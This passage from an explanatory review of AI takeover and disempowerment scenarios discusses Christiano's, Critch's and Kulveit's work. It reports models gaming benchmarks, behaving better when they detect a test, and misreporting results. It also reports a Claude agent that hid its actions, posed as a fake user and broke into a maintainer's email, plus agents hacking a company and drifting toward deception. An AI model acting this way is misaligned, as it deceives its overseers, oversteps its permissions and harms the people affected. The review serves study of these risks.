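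For a while, the influence-seekers provide useful services and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears. People understand the danger in general terms, but precautions are expensive and hard to justify without a clear warning. People may never see a medium-sized failure if they deal efficiently with small ones.

The danger becomes acute when society could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Influence-seekers do best by cooperating until that point, after which they may expect to gain more from a collapse. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures. These failures put other systems in conditions unlike their training, so those systems fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Other complex systems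 can break down in a similar way, but this breakdown leaves behind powerful influence-seekers that people probably can't get rid of.

One reader asked why influence-seekers would want such a collapse, since the most powerful of them would have the most to lose and should therefore police each other. The world might not survive if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely. Another reader answered that a joint failure does not need much coordination, and gave the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords in the same period. In the 2023 talk, Christiano limits his claim to AI systems that developers produced in a certain way. Systems with similar training could share a flaw without communicating.

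### Whether anyone takes over

Nobody in Part I has a plan to take control. Millions of systems pursue simple targets, and removing any one of them would barely change the risk. Part II is also agentless in the sense that it has no single culprit, but its influence-seekers are agents. They want to keep their power, and they stop cooperating when it suits them. If most of them were copies of one model, the story would be hard to distinguish from a takeover by a single AI.

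The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a comment that the essay's wording makes it hard to see how the story ends. He argued that by then every effective army would consist of machines, so AI systems in conflict with humanity could take what they wanted by force, and even a united humanity could not fight back. Shulman pointed to a Vox article that described Christiano's first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction and treated "influence" as skill at persuading people.

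Christiano agreed that robot armies were important in Part II and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected people to lose control before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than a clean war. He also thought stressing the war might make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. His essay concentrated on the last period in which people could still have changed course, and he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after, perhaps within a year or so.

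They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano thought people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for example by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. Shulman replied that an AI system could tamper with the camera, a problem Christiano had written about. Christiano expected that weaker AI systems would notice hints of tampering for a long time, but that this defence would eventually fail. His 2021 story, which ends with such a failure, suggests that the mild decline of Part I could also end in violence, even if no system sought power for later use.

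### Do current models game their grading?

In the 2023 talk, Christiano said that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. There is now plenty of evidence that models cheat on tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. When the instructions did not forbid cheating, models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks honestly. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files.

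Explicit warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still cheated under the strictest warning, and in four models a warning increased cheating. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. The warnings worked better than Christiano's story would suggest, but the story does predict this shift in method.

Some newer models cheat very rarely, at least on certain tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent. A gap this large suggests that developers' choices greatly affect how often models cheat, and that capable models do not have to cheat often.

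A low rate can also mean that a model recognises when someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tends to elicit cheating and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A model that behaves like Fable 5.2 would look safer in tests than it is in use. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

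Across peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, roughly a third as often as the next best model. When peralice checked some attempts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader at first seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

These experiments mostly concern the problem in Part I, where a system gets a good score without doing what people wanted. They do not show a model behaving well to gain power later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly separates cheating that is easy to detect, which developers can train away, from the problems that make alignment hard. It rates most current models as fairly well aligned.

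An incident from 2026 comes closer to Part II. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), published by Forbes Australia, reports that the UK AI Security Institute set a Claude agent a challenge, and that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete it. When the code's maintainer objected, the agent hid what it had done, created a second identity to pose as a user who supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. In this account, the agent was only trying to finish its task. But it treated a person's objection as an obstacle to get around, just as an influence-seeker would treat attempts to correct it.

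The same year, a group of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with one of the researchers who independently investigated the hack, which "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", according to the headline quotation. If the hack is that clear a warning, it weakens Christiano's worry that none would come, although people still have to act on it.

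### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano described the Claude incident in the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto. According to Field, he told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition describes the loss of physical power much more plainly than the 2019 essay did.

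Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of losing control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano told an interviewer in November that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1. Part of the reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. In the lectures he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He describes the September figures as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model, so the change shows how much recent progress has alarmed him but little about how a takeover would happen.

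Christiano's account of the mechanism has changed less than his account of the timing. In his September statement, he says that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control in pursuit of goals correlated with reward. But he now expects AI to automate AI research, perhaps soon. In the six months after full automation, algorithms could improve more than they did in almost a decade before it. His main concern is now much closer to the fast-takeoff variant of the 2019 essay, in which the crisis happens inside a laboratory. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

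In this faster version, identifiable people have more influence over the outcome. Christiano, who said he was speaking as a private citizen, thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in Toronto he described the obstacle as an attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will", which keeps companies going even when they recognise the danger.

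## Competition that continues whoever takes part

People may use the belief that someone else will do it anyway as an excuse, but the belief can still be true. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

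Critch illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because, although the people at the front mostly choose the route and the people at the back follow, they can trade places along the way and the group still arrives.

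Critch suspects that, for some dangers from AI, aligning or shutting down one company's system would not be enough to stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies face. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend to stay behind.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explains it in terms of roles. He thinks that whether a market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators explains more about how it fails than what any particular firm does. The process still needs agents, but who they are explains little.

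Critch expects a process this stable to have a control loop, something that corrects departures from its course. On the walk, the loop is the stragglers' habit of catching up. In an economy, it is competition, because slow producers lose business to fast ones. If a few firms refuse to automate, they shrink and the economy as a whole keeps getting faster. Nobody has to want this result, and Critch advises against treating the process as an agent with aims.

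Such processes can also be useful. Critch endorses a proposal for regulators to compete in a kind of market for ways to control AI risks, which could protect society whichever regulators took part. He counts a race to the bottom on safety standards as a harmful RAAP, but he cites later research showing that competition has sometimes pulled standards up or towards the middle, depending on the industry. An argument that relies on competition therefore also has to show whether it raises or lowers standards.

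### The production web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a business's accounts, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Under competitive pressure, companies in nearly every industry adopt the software, and some even replace their chief executives with it.

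The most automated companies close deals fastest, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this network, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, robots and programs replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

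For a while, people enjoy plentiful cheap goods. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition law mainly addresses harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' sites are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone and gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't.

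*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, and it retells the story as a case of "diffusion of responsibility". In this version, some idealistic companies keep their human workers and quickly lose to cheaper competitors. The software also starts with more ordinary goals, a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status that it picks up by imitating human business leaders.

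In this scenario, the causes fall into four steps. First, AI spreads because it helps its users. Companies then hand control to it because it speeds up their internal work and because automated companies prefer to deal with each other. Meanwhile, people fail to agree on when to slow down or stop. Finally, the companies form a closed loop in which neither their suppliers nor their customers give them a reason to protect human life. Even in the best case, shutting down the loop causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

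The last step is the hardest to explain. Competition explains why firms would replace their workers, but as Scott Alexander noted of his ascended economy, people would still own the firms and would presumably want the profits.

### Changing who does what

Critch's three slow versions of the story differ in who takes which step.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Management | Engineering | Management |
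| Payments | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the business |
| Regulators | Lose the paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries compete to relax the rules |
| Ending | Humanity dies out | Humanity dies out | Humanity dies out |

In all three, firms become more automated, people have less control, and the firms that produce fastest survive. The comparison suggests a swap test for any catastrophe story, which checks whether the ending changes when different actors carry out the steps. *AI 2027* fails this test at the vote, because more cautious committee members would have decided differently. Its race might pass, because the leader would still have had a reason to hurry if the Chinese company had led the American one. A story's ending can therefore depend on a decision even if the story contains a process that would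 continue whoever took part.

Passing the test does not make a story likely. Critch chose the endings himself, so his versions show only that he can reach the same ending with different participants. He suggests that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces behind them seem realistic.

Critch's changes are also fairly mild. Version 1c goes furthest, since the regulators resist more. They fail because some countries attract the automated companies with looser rules, and the stricter countries have to loosen theirs or lose influence. Citizens then ask for a shutdown, but governments could impose one only through a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The ending might differ if the largest economies agreed on strict rules early and shut out companies that broke them. Critch's versions change who automates and in what order,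 but none includes such an agreement.

One reviewer of the essay doubted another assumption, that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer thought Critch could answer most such objections by working out the scenarios in more detail. The objections still matter for how quickly the process could run.

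### How quickly could human-run firms lose ground?

In a simple selection model, the output of human-run firms grows at a rate g per year, and the output of firms without human managers grows at g + s. After t years, the ratio of human-run to automated output, called the odds, is the starting ratio multiplied by e^(−st). The common growth rate g cancels out, so how fast the odds fall depends only on the advantage s.

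If human-run firms start with 99 per cent of output, the odds are 99 to 1. They fall to even when e^(st) equals 99, after about 4.6/s years. That takes about 92 years if s = 0.05, a growth advantage of roughly 5 percentage points a year, and about 9 years if s = 0.5.

Most of the change comes late. Human-run firms still produce 91 per cent of output halfway to the crossover, after 46 years in the slow case or 4.6 in the fast one. This fits Critch and Russell's claim that the change would be hard to notice until it was too late to reverse. However, officials who tracked the ratio of human-run firms' output to all other output, rather than their share of the total, would see a steady decline from the start.

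The model assumes a constant advantage and no intervention. If s began at 0.5 but halved every five years, perhaps because human-run firms found work that customers preferred people to do, their share would level off at about 73 per cent. A tax that cancelled the advantage would freeze the shares where they were. The model also leaves out human-run firms that automate. In Critch's story, most human-run companies survive this way, which would make the human-run share fall faster.

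Human-run firms can produce more even as their share of output shrinks. With g = 0.03 and s = 0.05, they would produce about 16 times as much at the crossover as at the start. Selection on growth can make people economically marginal, but it would kill them only if the automated companies also took land, water or air that people need and people were unable to stop them.

### Would aligned companies do this?

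In the comments on Critch's essay, several researchers argued about whether the story could happen if each AI system did what its owner wanted. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought the automated companies were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not serve their users or owners. Christiano agreed, and asked Critch to describe a decision in which a company run by aligned AI would act against its shareholders.

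Christiano's aligned company would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other, so competition would not eliminate it. It would still use its resources as its shareholders wanted. Its automated chief executive would tell the board where the economy was heading and ask for help avoiding disaster. If food and oxygen became scarce, the company would work as hard to secure them as other companies worked to secure electricity.

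Critch answered that aligning each system with its owner does not fix how the systems interact. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with its board to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to stop holding them. The software warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but the boards can't arrange it among themselves.

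Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. He compared near-perfect alignment to the number 0.9999, which is nearly 1 but becomes nearly 0 when multiplied by itself a million times. The comparison fits a real economy only if small errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano expected an aligned system to help people correct them.

Christiano replied that it is a standard example of misalignment when software keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. One reader suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard the checks were. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the software would start out only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed. If a check took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

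They also disagreed about how much influence people would lose by spending some of their wealth on human needs, which corresponds to s in the selection model. Christiano thought the loss would be tiny. In his example, most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one reinvests only 95 per cent. That owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is slightly less than a third, which makes his case a little stronger. Growth of 10,000-fold would take about 300 years at 3 per cent a year, though an automated economy could grow much faster.

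Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people was small, but he was more worried about an early period in which those who ignored human values might gain a quick lead. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction in one starts to put efficiency first and makes that culture so productive that the other copies its methods to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders on either side.

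Christiano asked why the faction would be more productive than people who cared about human welfare and invested for the future. He also doubted that American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their countries would, since an American firm that gave away its methods would lose business to its Chinese rivals. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That could explain why automated companies trade on good terms, but not why they would stop paying their owners.

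Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its allies and China accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the world economy and an even larger share of AI and computing. They already regulate companies over dangers much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everybody else. Only a handful of governments would have to agree. Shulman concluded that good alignment between each system and its user would largely rule out Critch's scenarios. He thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

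Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race this century to give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3 per cent at most.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for a newsletter on alignment research, thought that poor coordination and poor intent alignment each make its story, and Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, much more plausible. He also thought a large improvement in either would make both stories hard to believe. Critch agreed.

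Critch was also willing to call the companies in his story misaligned, although he preferred "imperfectly aligned". The production web therefore illustrates how competition could lead people to accept badly aligned AI, even when they know the risk and would rather wait. It is a poor example of catastrophe with fully aligned AI.

### Owners who accept the outcome

Critch later gave a different explanation of why companies might stop serving people. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to willingly tolerate an economy that has no place for humans. Some will care only about their own goals or their own group, and others will think machines deserve to replace humanity. He calls acceptance of this replacement successionism. An AI system could obey such people perfectly and still help cause human extinction.

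This partly answers Christiano's question, because the company does what its owner wants and the owner doesn't care what happens to everyone else. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, Critch thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps 10 per cent, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. These impressions are weak evidence of how such people would act if they had to choose. Shulman's objection still applies, since the other 90 per cent or more would have strong reasons to stop them, but Critch expects the willing minority to gain power as the economy changes.

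By then Critch was much more pessimistic. He estimated a 35 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct after losing control of one of the first AI systems with human-level general abilities, and a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would hand over control gradually and die out later. He thought this handover was most likely between 2030 and 2040.

### Can well-behaved agents produce bad results together?

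Recent experiments support part of Critch's point about interaction. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each AI agent served a different user with a single agent that served everyone. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent.

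Rivalry was only part of the problem, because many agents were passive. In teams of four, 82 per cent of GPT-5.6-sol agents did something during the test, but in teams of sixteen only 25 per cent did. This differs from Critch's scenario, in which companies fail through ruthlessness.

Some of the remedies were simple. In a related test, four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline that left too little time for all the changes. When the researchers added a leader, told every agent the order of priority and had the leader drop the last change, the team achieved 97 per cent of the best result. The single agent had managed 92 or 93 per cent. Agents that follow instructions are evidently easier to coordinate, as Kosoy and Shulman would expect. But somebody had to set priorities for the whole team, and competing companies often have nobody in that position.

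In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

This was a collective failure without any harmful goal, but any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, whereas a company in Critch's production web loses by acting alone. The result also depended on who took part. In mixed groups, people increasingly chose the road that the agents avoided, and the imbalance grew with the proportion of agents. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

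### Moloch's Bargain

Critch's control loop requires competition to reward behaviour that people would not choose for its own sake. In *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its name from Alexander's essay on Moloch, El and Zou (2025) tested a small version of this with two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

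During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with a different biography. El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trained the model to produce messages like the winner. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful in their messages, and used another model, GPT-4o, to check the results for false claims and other harmful content.

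The table shows how the models trained with text feedback performed against their untrained versions. False content means product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
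| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the changes were small but clearly deceptive. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used populist language in campaign statements more often and encouraged unsafe behaviour on social media more often.

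El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off between competitive gains and harm look starker than it is. They report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, so they do not measure how much more a company would sell. The increases in harm are relative to low starting rates, and the 188.6 per cent rise took disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The 6.3 and 14 per cent figures come from different training methods, and their election figures combine one model's gain in votes with another's rise in disinformation.

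The link between winning and deceiving is also uneven. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change might come from the extra training rather than from competition.

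When El and Zou described the simulated audience using demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populist language still increased. On average, however, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The behaviour that competition rewards therefore depends partly on the audience.

Real people also compared Llama's sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people too, but not that the false claims were the reason. People who could check or return the product might also punish deception in a way that this audience could not.

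The experiment supports only one step of Critch's argument, that rewarding a model for winning can make it less honest. The competitors were just two messages from the same model, and no companies went out of business or copied a successful rival. The clearest parallel with the production web came during the research, when OpenAI's service refused to train a model on election content, though it had no similar rule for sales or social media. El and Zou still got their election results because anyone can download Qwen and Llama and train them without permission.

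Other experiments have let the competition continue for longer. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes agents that revise their own strategies while competing for bids. The agents drifted towards deception even though honest strategies could still succeed, mainly because deceptive strategies carried over better between tasks.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, found a less steady pattern among agents that had no special training to win. They analysed 20 simulations in which models ran competing vending machine businesses for a year. The models were told to make a profit but given no rules about honesty. Of 2,583 emails between the businesses, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. Most of these were false claims. The models' recorded reasoning confirmed a harmful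 intention in only 15 per cent of the cases that Li and colleagues could check.

An agent that had recently received such an email from a competitor had about 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Bad behaviour nevertheless became less common over the year, although these replies could have kept it going. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although one would expect it to under simple competitive pressure. Every simulation contained at least one such email, whichever models took part, but the rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent.

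## Institutions that no longer need people

Critch's production web becomes deadly once its companies need neither human workers nor human customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this idea to governments and culture. They argue that today's institutions serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people to run them, and that AI could end this need one task at a time. Their scenario does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that seeks power.

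### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' dependence on people, and nobody has to intend it. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its people even if its leaders care little about them. It also has a reason not to treat them too brutally, because its soldiers and police come from the same population and can refuse orders.

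Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment does more than explicit control to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Explicit control also relies on it. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers' labour, and a boycott hurts a company that needs the money boycotters spend from their wages. If AI did the work, people could keep every legal right to strike and boycott and still lose most of their influence.

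Modern economies support many people who contribute no labour, which seems to count against this theory. A reader raised this point in response to *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025), a follow-up essay by one of the paper's two lead authors. Another reader answered that workers care about relatives who can't work. On this view, pensioners and the very ill are safe because people whom institutions still need will stand up for them, so their safety doesn't show what would happen if institutions needed nobody. But it does suggest that people with bargaining power can protect those without it, if they care about them.

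### Economy, culture and state

American households account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers. So people make most goods and services for other people, who can buy them mainly because they work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with workers for the new tasks as well. In a simplified model they adapt from economists, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be a sign of safety.

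Companies would have reasons to switch even where AI was no better than a person. They can copy a trained system, unlike an expert, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Expectations could speed up the change, because students and employers who expect AI to take over a skill stop investing in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

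The argument about culture assumes that beliefs and customs compete to spread. Some spread by helping the people who hold them, as recipes and currency do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to pass it on. That limit disappears if AI systems write, recommend and discuss most cultural content. AI could also test variations much faster than people can learn to resist them.

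The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The paper describes this as a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. However, the pattern did little harm and spread partly because people enjoyed sharing it.

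States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The political scientist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

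Norway is one exception to the oil comparison. It was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But unlike oil, AI could replace the police officers, soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws that nobody could understand unless AI explained them.

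### How a loss in one area weakens the others

These systems can check each other, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier.

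Protecting people from one harm can also expose them to another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also regulates AI-generated media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they know. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power, but it would also make it easier for AI-made culture to influence the state by changing what voters want.

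In his follow-up essay, Kulveit describes how people avoid this problem in conversation. When he says automation will weaken workers, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state will need its citizens less, they appeal to democratic values. When he questions whether those values will last, they return to an economic or political solution. He calls this a shell game. He also describes a "flinch", in which listeners change the subject to a more familiar AI risk. He thinks AI companies have little incentive to examine the argument.

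Several readers found Kulveit's psychological explanation unnecessary. One, who had read the paper's summary, thought the scenario unlikely because power would probably be more concentrated and takeoff faster. Others wanted a detailed account of how a particular democracy or economy would change over the next few years. Kulveit is right that three defences protect much less than they seem to if the same cause weakens all of them. But the defences could still hold if one of them does not depend on human labour, and ownership is the most promising candidate.

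### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, published a critique in August 2025, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that relies heavily on ownership. He accepts that people may no longer earn wages, but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people and could use AI to invest it well. Wealthy humans would remain the main customers for culture, so AI systems that produced it would have to please them. The heads of governments and AI companies would keep their formal powers and would have honest AI advisers to warn them of any threat to those powers.

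Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects this process to end in power concentration, where a few people keep control and nearly everyone else loses it. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment lead either to that outcome or to ordinary misalignment. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote the critique after a couple of days' work and described it as very rough, so the factor of ten is a considered impression rather than a modelled estimate.

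Davidson also asks why the three systems would not reinforce each other in a good direction, since they start out serving people fairly well. Rich humans could fund culture that favours human interests and elect governments that protect human property. A co-author of the paper replies that economy and culture could just as easily go wrong together, especially if people came to believe they should hand power to AI as fast as possible. Feedback by itself favours neither outcome, so the result depends on whether the pressure to automate is stronger than the efforts of people who still have money and votes.

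The two sides also use "alignment" differently. Kulveit replied that his argument does not need misaligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he agrees with Davidson. Davidson said that even under the weaker definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

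He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. A well-aligned system might be wiser and less selfish than a human official, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake. This is a fair criticism of any measure that only counts the decisions people make. A company owner who delegates a purchase to a competent agent still controls the purchase, provided the owner can find out what happened and reverse it.

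### Could owners lose control of their capital?

Much of the dispute depends on how quickly people lose control of the assets they own. They lose control of an asset when they no longer decide what it does, whoever holds the legal title. If each year people lose a fraction d of the assets they still control, and recover none, they control (1 − d)^t of the original total after t years. At 3 per cent a year, they control about 40 per cent after 30 years. If d is zero, they keep control of all their assets, however little they work.

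| Slips each year | Still under human direction after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. The owners might not notice a problem, because their wealth could keep growing. If all assets, including those people no longer control, grow by 5 per cent a year, and people lose control of 3 per cent of their assets each year, they would still direct about 73 per cent more after 30 years than at the start. Their share of all assets would shrink, so they would be disempowered in relative but not absolute terms.

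People might also take some assets back. If they recovered 10 per cent of what had slipped each year, their share would level off at about 77 per cent, because 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03) is about 0.77. Davidson expects a slow process to leave time for such corrections, so he thinks most work on the problem can wait until it starts to appear. One reader of Kulveit's essay warned that, at the current pace of AI progress, "gradual" might mean anything from a few months to several years, which would leave much less time.

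The calculation depends on how strong the reasons are for expecting any slippage. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own property themselves, because an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and still collect the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, he expects competition among cheap copies to push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent.

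A co-author replied that this argument would also mean that companies could never grow. Some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build lasting advantages. The co-author added that a machine could blur the line between its own consumption and its business costs, for example by recording computing power it wanted for its own purposes as an investment on behalf of its owner. Davidson agreed that this was a distinctive way for the economy to tip towards AI preferences, and one that would avoid tax.

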